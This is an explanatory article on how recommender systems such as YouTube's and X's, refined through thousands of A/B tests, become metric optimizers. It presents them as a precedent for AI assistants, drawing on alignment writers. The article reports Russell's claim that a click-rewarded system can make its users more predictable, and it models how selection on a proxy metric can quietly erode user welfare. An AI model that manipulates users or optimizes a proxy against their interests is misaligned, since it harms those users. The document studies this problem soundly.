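# How metric-driven iteration turned recommender systems into optimizers, and what this implies for AI assistants

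## What recommender systems are and what they are a precedent for

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. The items may be posts, videos, songs, news articles or products. Recommender systems produce Facebook's news feed, the YouTube homepage and Amazon's product suggestions. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) explain in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that a search engine needs a query, while a recommender usually works without one. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that this leaves the operator almost free to decide what fills the screen.

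Suppose someone with a squeaking bicycle brake watches two repair videos on YouTube. The next morning, the homepage offers a third repair video, a film of a mountain descent and a review of bicycle lights. Software chose these by comparing the person's viewing record with other people's, estimating how long the person would watch each candidate video, and putting the videos with the highest estimates near the top. According to Narayanan, most large platforms do some version of this, based on how similar people reacted to similar items.

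Writers on AI safety are interested in these systems because they see them as a case where ordinary commercial engineering produced something that very reliably raises a number, though nobody planned to build a machine that pursues goals. If they are right, the same could happen with general AI assistants, the language-model products that answer questions, write and carry out tasks on request. The argument depends on a few words that people use loosely, especially "optimizer".

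### From chronological order to learned ranking

Before feeds, editors decided the order of stories. A newspaper's front page is a ranking, and every reader gets the same one. Early social media had no editor, and users saw posts from the accounts they followed, roughly newest first. In the 2000s, neither Facebook nor Twitter had a button for sharing someone else's post. Once they added one, users could spread posts far beyond the author's followers, but Twitter kept showing posts in chronological order until 2016.

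Amazon launched the first widely known large system for learned recommendation in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Both used collaborative filtering, which amounts to "customers who bought this also bought that". In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for the most accurate predictions. The leading entries used a method that infers hidden attributes of films and viewers from the ratings alone. The method cannot label these attributes, but it can use them to predict whether a viewer will like a film they have never come across.

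Social media companies came to this late. Around 2010, Facebook ordered its feed with a formula called EdgeRank, which combined a score for how close the user was to the poster, a weight for the type of item (photos above text, for example) and the item's age. Engineers set the weights by hand. Machine learning then replaced the formula, so engineers no longer had to guess whether users preferred photos to text. A model could estimate this separately for each user. By the time ByteDance launched TikTok in 2016, a company could build the whole product around the recommender, with followed accounts as an extra. The order of posts matters even where users choose whom to follow. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

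What the engineers kept was the choice of what to predict and how much each predicted reaction should count.

### Metrics, proxies and two loops

Engagement means recorded user behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. It is useful to engineers because it is available quickly and for every item. A company may care about revenue, or about whether people come back next year, but Narayanan points out that nobody has a good way to trace these outcomes back to the decision to show one person one video at one moment. In contrast, the platform records within seconds whether that person clicked. Alissa Cooper and Zander Arnao (2025), of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describe ranking by predicted engagement as the dominant way to build a social media feed.

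A metric is a quantity that a company measures to judge whether a change is an improvement. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something valued but hard to measure. Engagement is a proxy for the company's income, because attention sells advertising, and for the user's satisfaction, because people presumably watch what they like. The link to satisfaction is weaker. Cooper and Arnao compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, even though the guest was eating on impulse and had meant to eat better.

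In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares the groups' behaviour. If the metric is watch time and the group with the new version watches more, the company releases that version to everyone.

The inner loop trains the ranking model on user data. The model predicts a reaction, the user reacts or doesn't, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make its next predictions more accurate. In the outer loop, engineers propose a change (a new input, a heavier weight on comments, a different button), test it, ship it if the metric rises, and start again. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) found in *What are you optimizing for?* that this process is one of companies' standard tools. A company that wants more of some quality in its feed can track it as a headline metric and favour the changes that raise it.

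The loops are worth distinguishing because even a model that predicts clicks perfectly has no tendency to increase them until someone sorts the feed by its predictions and then checks whether the sorted feed performed better.

### Optimizing systems and agents

An agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal, often over several steps. Optimizing systems are a broader category. They reliably push a quantity in one direction despite disturbances, and they may include people. This distinction follows Alex Flint's work. *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a wide range of starting points towards a much smaller set of end states, and continues to do so when disturbed.

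His simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly nudging a guess closer to the answer. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. Billiard balls fail the test, since moving one in mid-play changes the final state of the whole table. A tree passes because it grows back towards full size even if someone cuts off a branch or the whole trunk at its base. No part of the tree holds a plan, so it is an optimizing system without being a goal-directed agent. A robot with the goal of moving a ball to a certain spot is both. A neural network that identifies faces in photographs is neither, because it takes an input, gives an output and stops.

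A ranking model by itself looks a lot like the face recognizer. It takes a user and an item and returns a number. But the model and the company that runs it plausibly form an optimizing system in Flint's sense. Flint imagines a building crew sealed in with their materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and pulls down a wall, the crew rebuilds it the next day, so the crew, materials and site together count as one optimizing system. Similarly, if a bug or a change in taste reduced watch time, a recommender company's engineers would notice, try fixes and keep the ones that restored it. Carvalho (2022) writes in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* that recommender operators *select* for improving some metric.

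Flint thinks there is often no answer to the question of which part of a system is the optimizer, such as the model or the engineers. A person trying to make money would stop making it without a liver, but the liver isn't a money-maximizer. It makes no more sense to ask whether the planet or the star is "doing" the orbiting. A ranking model certainly plays a more direct part in the optimizing than a liver does in making money, but the system that recovers from disturbances is the company together with its model, and a description of the model alone would leave out the rest of that system.

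Flint also compares systems by how small a change can redirect them. Altering a few memory cells can give a robot a new goal, but adjusting a few atoms can't make a ball roll to the top of a valley. A recommender company resembles the robot on this measure, because if someone replaces its metric, the same engineers, tests and models start optimizing for the new one.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimization. A selection process generates many candidates, scores them and keeps the best, as in natural selection. A control process has only one run and uses feedback to steer as it goes, like a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile. The two are often nested, because a common way to find a good controller is to search through many designs.

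Recommenders involve both selection and control. Sorting a few hundred candidate videos by score is selection in its most basic form, and Demski notes that a single pass like this can achieve only a limited amount. The outer loop repeats selection many times, and he attributes the real power to that repetition. But its trials affect real users, since the people in the losing half of an A/B test get the worse feed. Demski leans towards calling a problem control when every trial has consequences of this kind, so the outer loop doesn't fit neatly into either of his categories.

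He also doesn't say exactly where agents begin. He considers a chess program that searches through possible moves clearly agent-like, but he suspects the threshold comes earlier, and he calls plants "relatively agentic", which is hard to reconcile with Flint's tree. The vocabulary is unsettled, and Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, concedes in *Defining optimization* that no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system exists. The group still cares where agents begin because it regards them as especially dangerous. Its reason is that agents, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, are trying to bring about a change.

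### Who made the argument, and for what purpose

In a 2019 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argued that popular recommender systems optimize metrics that are easy to measure but only weakly correlated with what users care about. They called the effort to improve those metrics, which included thousands of engineers as well as machine learning and computing power, one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world.

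Vendrov and Nixon wanted to recruit programmers and designers to build recommenders that serve users better, partly for the users' sake. Assuming that better recommenders would improve the time people spend on them by 1%, they put the current loss at about a million years of healthy life every year, though Vendrov adds that he has very low confidence that the essay's numbers mean anything. Their main argument was that this work would be practice for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of that field's concern is with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Vendrov and Nixon thought recommenders posed several of the same technical problems and already had billions of users to supply feedback. One problem is resisting manipulation, since intelligence agencies and marketing firms constantly attack these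 systems with more resources than any in-house team of testers could have. Another is learning what people value from what they write.

They guessed that aligning recommenders robustly would solve 1 to 10% of the alignment problem for AGI, though they said they could imagine 0.1% or 90%. They also acknowledged objections. Companies might fix recommenders anyway once doing so became profitable, and a well-behaved recommender might lead people to trust AI that doesn't deserve it. The essay opened with a list of harms, including addiction and political radicalization. In October 2021, after a reader objected, they added a note that the evidence tying concrete harms to recommenders was weak and speculative, and that their main argument did not strongly depend on it.

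In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell used recommenders to show what can go wrong when a machine pursues a fixed objective. He claimed that a system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making its users more predictable. In a 2021 paper, Stray, Vendrov, Nixon and colleagues proposed that people who build recommenders should borrow ideas from AI alignment, such as learning values from users interactively.

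In all three works the story of an optimizer that nobody planned is closer to a premise than to a conclusion.

### Three claims inside the precedent

As a precedent for AI assistants, the story makes three claims:

1. Nobody designed a goal-pursuing agent.
2. Repeated selection on a metric produced an effective optimizer.
3. Nobody chose the side effects, meaning the consequences of optimization that the metric does not count.

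Any of these could be false while the others are true. A company might select on a metric for years and gain little, or gain a lot and know what it was doing to people.

The history of ranking mostly fits the claim about design. Engineers at Amazon built a table of what people bought together, engineers at Facebook wrote a formula, and their successors trained predictors. The claim fits less well when operators use reinforcement learning, which trains a program on the rewards its actions bring. Carvalho lists this method alongside human selection as a way of fitting a recommender to its metric, and a team that uses it comes much closer to designing an agent.

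A metric that keeps rising from test to test and holds its gains would be evidence for the claim about selection. Narayanan reports that the chance of a user engaging with a recommended post is below 1% on most platforms and only a little over 5% even on TikTok, which raises doubt about whether these systems are powerful optimizers. He answers that they predict individuals poorly but are accurate in the aggregate.

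Advertisements that show earwax and toenail fungus illustrate the claim about side effects. Narayanan thinks they almost certainly come from optimizing for clicks. If one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the advertising software records a success, but the metric doesn't count the people who recoil. One objection is that a company that learns of a side effect and keeps the metric has, in a sense, chosen it. In an economic model by Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026), platforms have an incentive to amplify harmful content because it raises engagement. Such a model establishes a motive but doesn't show what any particular company knew. Cooper and Arnao go further, arguing that platforms deliberately fine-tune their products to exploit impulsive behaviour. Laura Edelson, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, also traces feed design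 to the business model, and compares platforms to carmakers, for whom the safest choice is sometimes not the most profitable one.

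## How a ranking model turns predicted reactions into a feed

A large platform holds too many items to run its most accurate model on all of them whenever someone opens the app, so it narrows them down in stages. A fast, rough method first retrieves a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model predicts how the user would react to each one, and a formula combines these predictions into a single ranking score. Rules then remove some items and move others to keep the feed varied, and the app displays the resulting list. The platform logs what the user does next, and engineers retrain the models on the log.

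Most companies don't publish the details of their ranking systems. Much of what outsiders know comes from two papers by YouTube engineers, from 2016 and 2019, and from the ranking code that X (formerly Twitter) published in 2026. The papers are old enough that YouTube may have replaced the systems they describe, but they explain the reasons for design choices, which published code rarely does.

### YouTube's 2016 design

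*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described a system of two neural networks. The first narrowed millions of videos down to a few hundred candidates. It was trained to predict which video a user watched next from the user's earlier views and searches. In training, it learned to represent each user and each video as a list of numbers, or a point in space, with users close to the videos they were likely to watch. The system then selected the videos nearest to the user's point as candidates.

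The most accurate predictions didn't always make the best homepage. Someone who has just searched for Taylor Swift will probably watch a video from the search results next, so a network given that search can predict accurately by filling the homepage with the same results. Such a homepage does very badly with users. The engineers therefore removed the order of past searches from the network's input, although it would have made the predictions more accurate.

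The second network put the candidates in order. Covington and his co-authors wanted to rank them by expected watch time per impression rather than by the probability of a click, which they warned often promotes deceptive videos that people abandon. An impression is one display of a video to one user, and most impressions lead to no click and so to no watch time.

Their solution was to train a click predictor on weighted examples. They used logistic regression, a standard method that learns the odds of an event, meaning the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. In the weighted version, an impression without a click counted once. An impression with a click counted in proportion to the time the user then spent watching, so a click followed by 300 seconds of viewing counted 300 times if the unit is seconds. Suppose a certain kind of video gets N impressions and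 k clicks, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ. The model then learns

odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

The expected watch time per impression is the same sum divided by N. Clicks are rare, so N − k is close to N and the odds are close to the expected watch time.

In a made-up example, an honest repair video gets 20 clicks from 1,000 impressions, and each click leads to 300 seconds of watching. The odds are 6,000 / 980, or about 6.1, close to the true average of 6.0 seconds per impression. A second video with a misleading thumbnail gets 50 clicks from 1,000 impressions, but people leave after 30 seconds. Its odds are 1,500 / 950, or about 1.6, against a true average of 1.5. Ranking by expected watch time puts the first video well ahead, even though the second gets more clicks.

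The engineers thus built their preference for watch time into the model's training. The output was a single number, already in units close to seconds, and a minute of one video counted as much as a minute of any other.

### YouTube's 2019 design

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Zhe Zhao and colleagues, describes a later ranking system that chose the videos YouTube suggested alongside the one a user was watching. The system predicted several reactions to each candidate video. Some were forms of engagement, such as clicks and watch time. Others were meant as signs of satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and the ratings users gave in surveys.

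A network that learns several tasks at once can do worse on each when the tasks conflict. What makes people click on a video may be a poor predictor of whether they will like it. Zhao's team gave the network several sub-networks, called experts, and gave each task its own "gate", a small component that learns how much to use each expert. The click and like predictions could then share the experts that helped with both and otherwise rely on different ones. A formula multiplied the weighted predictions into one score, and the engineers tuned the weights by hand.

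The paper also dealt with position bias, people's tendency to click on the first item in a list partly because it is first. A model that learns from the log without allowing for this will conclude that whatever the previous version put on top was especially attractive, and will put it on top again. To correct for it, the team trained a second, much smaller network next to the main one and added the two outputs:

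predicted log-odds of a click = f(user, video) + g(position, device)

The small network g could account for the clicks that came from position, which left the main network f to learn how much the video itself appealed to the user. New candidates had no positions yet, so the system treated position as missing when it ranked them. The engineers also hid the position in a random 10% of training examples to keep the model from relying on it too heavily. In a live test, this design raised YouTube's engagement metric by 0.24%. Simply adding position to the main network's inputs lowered the metric slightly.

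The method corrects for where a video appeared, but it can't supply data on videos that the earlier system never showed.

### X's pipeline in 2026

X published the structure of its new ranking system in January 2026, but exactly how the system evaluated posts remained unclear, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. On 13 August, X filled much of that gap by adding the weights it uses in production and the code that trains and runs its ranking model, as *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported on a Russian security news site. Some parts remain private, including the systems that use the language model Grok to predict whether a post might break X's rules (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*).

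The most detailed description of the August code is *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post whose author read the repository with the help of AI. When a user opens the "For You" feed, a component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, using learned representations of users and posts much as YouTube did in 2016. These and some smaller sources produce a few thousand candidates. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

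Phoenix also makes the predictions, using a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It estimates how likely the user is to like a given post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author or report it, among other reactions, and how many seconds the user would spend looking at it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the number of predictions at about sixty, while codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, counted 18 probabilities and one other quantity in an earlier release of the code. Phoenix scores each candidate post separately, so a post's score doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. This lets X store scored candidates for three minutes and reuse them if the user refreshes the feed.

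### The weighted sum

X combines the predictions with this formula, in which the sum runs over all the reactions:

score = Σ (weight of the reaction × predicted probability of the reaction)

Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, printed a table of the August weights along with the line of X's configuration file that sets the one for copied links. This marketing agency's figures agree with those of Antipov and of *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The main ones are:

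| Reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share the post | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending the post in a direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Visiting the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Suppose Phoenix has to rank two posts for one user. Post A is a pleasant photograph that many people would like, and post B is an opinion that many people would reply to. The probabilities below are invented, the weights come from X, and the example leaves out all other reactions.

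| Reaction | Weight | A: probability | A: contribution | B: probability | B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| **Score** | | | **0.120** | | **0.235** |

Post B goes first, with almost twice the score. Now suppose someone at X decides that a reply is worth no more than a like and cuts its weight to 0.5. Post A then scores 0.075 and post B 0.055, so A goes first, although the user, the posts and the model's predictions are all the same as before. The order flips at a reply weight of about 1.17, so anyone who sets the weight higher than that puts B first for this user, whether or not they have considered posts like these.

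When X published the weights, a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because the negative weight on a report (234) is 468 times as large as the weight on a like (0.5). X's developers added a comment to the code the next day to explain the mistake. The formula uses the probability that this particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports it has received. According to the developers, the probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like. On those figures, the typical report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

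The report weight matters a lot when the predicted chance of a report is unusually high. In the example, B leads A by 0.115. That lead would disappear if the predicted chance of the user reporting B were 1 in 2,000 higher than for A. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, written about an earlier release, argued that the high weight on negative feedback was good because users can improve their feeds by marking what they don't want.

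Viewing time has a weight of only 0.004 per second. Taken at face value, an expected 30 seconds of viewing would add 0.12 to a post's score, as much as the whole score of post A in the example. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions against this reading because the weight's real effect depends on how the model scales its predictions.

### After the score

X adjusts the scores before it fills the screen. One adjustment prevents a single author from taking over the feed. The author's highest-scoring post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on towards a minimum of 25%. In general, a post that comes after k others by the same author keeps this share of its score:

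0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts by accounts the user follows. Only original posts by followed accounts avoid this reduction. These rules can reverse the order set by the predictions. Suppose post A is an original post by someone the user follows, and post B is the second post by a stranger. B's score drops from 0.235 to about 0.110, below A's 0.120.

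To help new authors, X can also lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place if the post has had fewer than 1,000 impressions. The post would otherwise be unlikely to rank high enough to be seen, and without impressions there would be no reactions for the model to learn from. A final step identifies similar posts and makes the feed more varied, which lowers the total score somewhat.

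X then selects 50 posts but displays only 35, because a separate system still has to check each post and may remove some. That system applies stricter rules to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. One of its spam detectors catches a lot of spam but also flags some legitimate posts. X accepts those mistakes when it recommends a stranger's post, but not when the user follows the author, so the same post can reach a follower and disappear from everyone else's feed. X adds advertisements last and may rearrange the posts so that the advertisements appear next to suitable content.

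### Logging and retraining

The user's reactions to the displayed posts are logged and become the examples for the next round of the inner loop. Someone has to decide which reactions to include. Antipov reports that X counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the post appeared in the person's home feed. If members of a group chat all open a shared link to a post and report it, those reports shouldn't affect the ranking as much as reports from the home feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes, however, that coordinated reports could still influence moderation and other systems outside the formula.

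The log also depends on earlier weights. If X gives replies a high weight, users see more posts that invite replies, and the next model trains on more examples of such posts and fewer of everything else. Some companies also train the recommender by reinforcement learning on the results of its own recommendations.

### What the model learns and what people set

*X just open sourced its algorithm*, an article in the newsletter helloai, quotes documentation in which X's developers say they "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". This describes the inputs to Phoenix, which learns from data to predict the probability of a reply from a user's history. The data do not determine how much a reply should count, so someone at X has to choose a number for that. Without that number, even the most accurate model possible could not determine whether post A or post B should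 rank higher.

That choice is easy to miss because it looks like a technical adjustment. Foreground Digital points to a comment above the weights in X's code, which says that each weight reflects both how much X values the action and how often the action occurs. In the example, the user is a hundred times more likely to like post A than to copy its link. With equal weights, the copied link would have almost no influence on the score, so scaling it up seems sensible. A weight of 50 would give the two reactions equal influence on A's score, while X's weight of 20 gives the copied link two-fifths of the influence of the like. An engineer can measure how rare an action is, but deciding how much influence a rare action deserves requires a judgement about what the feed is for. Because the weight combines both considerations, a reader of the code can't tell how much of the 20 adjusts for rarity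 and how much reflects the value X places on the action.

Choosing which reactions to list is also a judgement. A reply counts the same whether the user thanks the author or insults them. X measures visits to the author's profile but gives them a weight of zero, so they don't affect the ranking. The list leaves out regret about an evening spent on the app, because users have no button to report it.

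People also keep changing the weights. When Twitter first published ranking code in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. In August 2026 a reply was worth five reposts, as retweets are now called. Peter Mick, an X user who reads every release with an AI model's help, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" then went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October. Both increases in size are exactly 10%, so they look much more like manual adjustments than a model's estimates.

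By about the end of November, the weight of "not interested" had reached −55.72. Mick presents this as a tougher penalty, and it was tougher than the week before, but measured in likes it was milder than in August. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, and the weight of a like had meanwhile risen from 0.5 to 0.708. One "not interested" carried as much weight as 86 likes in August and about 79 in Mick's latest figures.

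Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave a reason for one change. He said the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait (posts meant to make people angry) in users' feeds. In a statement added to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said X had responded by giving replies to friends' posts a "15x boost". The change in the published code is smaller. When the user and the author follow each other, the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. In the example, if the user and the author of post A followed each other, A would score 0.27 and move ahead of B, even though the model's predictions would be the same.

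## How thousands of A/B tests improve a product against its metric

X raised the weight on friends' replies from 5 to 20. A company considering a change like that can run an A/B test to decide whether to make it. Much of the published detail about the outer loop comes from Microsoft, whose engineers wrote a long series of papers about testing changes to the search engine Bing. Bing isn't a recommender system, but companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Netflix test their recommendations the same way, according to *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, who ran such tests at Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn.

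### One turn of the loop

In 2012, a Microsoft employee suggested lengthening the titles of Bing's ads by adding the first line of each ad's text. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and nobody built it for more than six months. Then a developer noticed how easy it would be to code and built a variant of Bing with the longer titles.

Software then assigned users at random to the variant (the treatment) or to the existing Bing (the control), and kept each user in the same group on later visits. Random assignment makes the two groups alike except for luck. A holiday or a rival's new product affects both equally, so a difference between them that is too large for luck must come from the change. To compare the groups, the company uses its overall evaluation criterion (OEC), the metric or weighted set of metrics that decides which version it ships:

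effect = (OEC in treatment − OEC in control) / OEC in control

Two groups that see identical versions will still differ a little, so Microsoft treats an effect as real only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

Within hours, the longer titles raised revenue so much that they set off an alert, which usually indicates a bug such as double billing. This time there was no bug. Revenue had risen by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, and the metrics for user experience had not dropped significantly. Once a company ships a successful change like this, the new version becomes the control that the next idea has to beat.

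Kohavi, Tang and Xu set two requirements for an overall evaluation criterion (OEC). A company must be able to measure it within the few weeks a test runs, and must believe that raising it serves the company's long-term goals. Revenue alone fails the second requirement because a team could raise it by covering the page with ads. Bing's OEC weighs revenue against measures of user experience, such as how often people come back.

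### Winning without an explanation

Repeating this procedure is a search. Each round keeps whichever version scores higher, so the product's OEC score rises even if nobody knows why the winners won. Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's experimentation team, told an audience that tests ["tell you which variant won, not why"](Kohavi, in *Lessons from Running A/B/n Tests for 12 years*). The OEC is also called a "fitness function", a term from the study of evolution, where selection also works without anyone understanding it.

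In 2013, for example, Bing's engineers tested slightly darker blues and greens in the titles of search results and a slightly lighter black in the captions. The differences were barely visible, but users found what they wanted more often and faster. Designers doubted the result, so Microsoft repeated the test on 32 million users, with similar results. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) puts the value of the new colours at more than $10 million a year. The article doesn't explain why the colours worked, and Microsoft didn't need an explanation to use them.

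Choosing changes by their measured effect, without regard to the cause, also lets errors through. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in a paper also titled *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a change that made Bing slightly slower and yet seemed to make users click more. Some browsers cancel the message that reports a click when the user leaves the page. The delay gave more of these messages time to arrive, so more clicks were recorded even though users hadn't changed their behaviour. Errors also arise by chance. If a company tests 10,000 changes that do nothing, about 250 will look like significant improvements at Microsoft's usual threshold.

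### The scale of the search

Most ideas that companies test don't help. Kohavi and Thomke reported in 2017 that about a third of the ideas tested across Microsoft helped, a third made no difference and a third did harm. At Google and Bing, only 10% to 20% of tests had positive results. Engineers are evidently poor at guessing which ideas will work, but a company can make up for this by running enough tests. Bing ran more than 10,000 a year, so even a 10% success rate would produce 1,000 improvements a year.

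In 2013, Bing had over 200 tests running on any given day, as Kohavi, Deng and colleagues wrote in *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale*. By December 2016 the number was 300 to 500, according to slides by Pavel Dmitriev of Microsoft (2016). Each variant reached at least 100,000 users and sometimes tens of millions. Bing kept 10% of eligible users out of all tests as a holdout group and changed the group's members once a year.

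Kohavi and Thomke wrote that Bing made dozens of revenue-related changes a month, which together raised its revenue per search by 10% to 25% each year. If Bing made 30 changes a month, the average change added only 0.03% to 0.06%. This is some of the best public evidence that repeated selection on a metric produces an effective optimizer, though Kohavi ran the A/B tests himself and was recommending them in a business magazine. Kohavi and Thomke also say the tests were a major reason Bing's share of American desktop searches grew from 8% in 2009 to 23%. That claim is harder to accept because Bing was also the default search engine in Microsoft's own browser.

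### Agents that write the variants

By Dmitriev's account, Bing's testing system was the bottleneck until 2014. After that, the limit was how fast engineers could code new ideas. Companies have since begun to use agents built on language models to do that coding.

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube in which Google's Gemini models propose changes to a ranking model, write the code and choose which candidates to test on users. One agent runs every five minutes to suggest candidates, train them and score them on past data. A second agent ranks the candidates once a day, moves the best into live tests and ends unpromising tests. The agents can also rewrite the reward, the formula that defines what the ranking model learns to predict. One pattern they found in the logs is that videos people share also have higher watch times.

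Wang and colleagues describe the whole arrangement as one optimization inside another, which matches the inner and outer loops. Let Φ stand for everything the engineers or agents can change, such as the model's structure and its reward, and θ for the numbers the model learns in training. Then

inner loop: θ*(Φ) = the θ with the lowest training error, given Φ

outer loop: Φ* = the Φ for which θ*(Φ) does best on the company's long-term metrics

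If the reward is badly chosen, a model can improve its training score while serving users worse.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, reports in *AgentX* (2026) that three AI workers turned 374 ideas into 10 changes ready for launch in three weeks, and that users spent 0.561% more time in the app as a result. These are the company's own figures. In other systems, people still control some steps. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes an agent that writes the code for a test and schedules it, but a person must review the test before it starts. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a system in which people chose the objective and controlled the live tests. Its agents raised search volume by 0.23%, partly with designs the team had never tried.

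### What selection does to a quantity nobody counts

Suppose that every proposed change has two effects, measured in percent. One is its effect on the metric, x, and the other is its effect on users' welfare, y. The company measures x and ignores y. Across all proposals, let both effects average zero and follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation s, and let r be the correlation between them. Among changes with a given x, the average of y is then r times x. Since the company chooses by x alone, the same holds for the whole set of changes it ships:

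average y of shipped changes = r × average x of shipped changes

When r is negative, changes that raise the metric tend to be slightly worse for users, and this can affect the product even if nobody intends it.

Take 1,000 tests with s = 0.25%, about the size of the 0.24% gain that YouTube's engineers got by correcting for position bias. The company ships a change whenever x is more than 0.25%, and r is −0.2, a weak correlation. On a bell curve, about 16% of cases lie more than one standard deviation above the average, so about 159 changes ship. They raise the metric by 0.38% each on average and lower welfare by 0.08%. The effects compound:

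metric: 1.0038¹⁵⁹ ≈ 1.83, a rise of about 83%

welfare: 0.99924¹⁵⁹ ≈ 0.89, a fall of about 11%

It would be very hard to notice this from inside the loop. About 60 of the 159 changes are actually good for users, so anyone who examined a few launches would find a mixture. An average loss of 0.08% is also too small for an ordinary test to detect. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs about

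16 × (standard deviation between users / average)² / effect²

users. If the standard deviation is as large as the average, that comes to 25 million users per group, and the company would need a measure of welfare in the first place.

The example assumes that the company measures x without error. If the error were as large as the real effects, about 240 changes would pass the same threshold. Their measured gains would average 0.46%, but their true gains would average half that. The metric would rise by about 73% and welfare would fall by about 10%. Error therefore makes the optimization less efficient but no safer, because each point gained on the metric still reduces users' welfare by the same amount.

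A more doubtful assumption is that effects last and add up. A new button may attract clicks for a week because it is new, and two changes that each help may do nothing together. The correlation may also change as the product does. The most important limitation is that nobody knows r for any real platform. If r were +0.2, the same 159 changes would raise welfare by about 13%. The calculation shows how unintended harm could build up, but finding out whether it did would require measurements of users.

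### Three metrics that rewarded a worse product

A bug in a Bing test once gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the ads looked better by comparison. Both metrics counted directly toward the goals of Bing's executives, who wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. Kohavi and colleagues remark that if short tests should be judged by these metrics, Microsoft should have made its search results worse on purpose.

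Their repair was to split the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 people each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug that forces people to search more might raise queries per session to 2.2 and the total to 22,000. If people then get annoyed and come back only 8 times a month, the total falls to 17,600. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its OEC and tried to reduce queries per session, as long as users still found what they were looking for. The number of users can't be part of the OEC because the test's design fixes the size of each group.

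Sessions per user is hard to measure precisely, and running a test for longer hardly helps, because differences between users grow along with the data. Kohavi and colleagues also had to assume that a better experience attracts new users, which they couldn't check with this kind of test. Their reasoning also depends on how people use search. People search to finish a task, so a quick exit followed by a later return is a good sign. But people often open a feed without a task in mind, and their frequent returns could come from satisfaction or from a habit they would like to break.

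Amazon had a similar problem with pop-up ads. Greg Linden, who worked there, recalls in *Puzzling outcomes in A/B testing* (2012) that the ads won their A/B tests and stayed on the site for months. Amazon removed them only when its staff could show that the ads hurt customer happiness and Amazon's revenue in the long term.

At Google, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang studied the problem more systematically in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015). They tested whether bad ads teach people to ignore ads, which they call ads blindness. For example, they showed one group more ads than another, then gave both groups the same version again. Any difference that remained had to come from what users had learned. Simply running an A/B test for months wouldn't have isolated this effect, because it is slow, and seasons and other changes to the product can shift the results by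 more.

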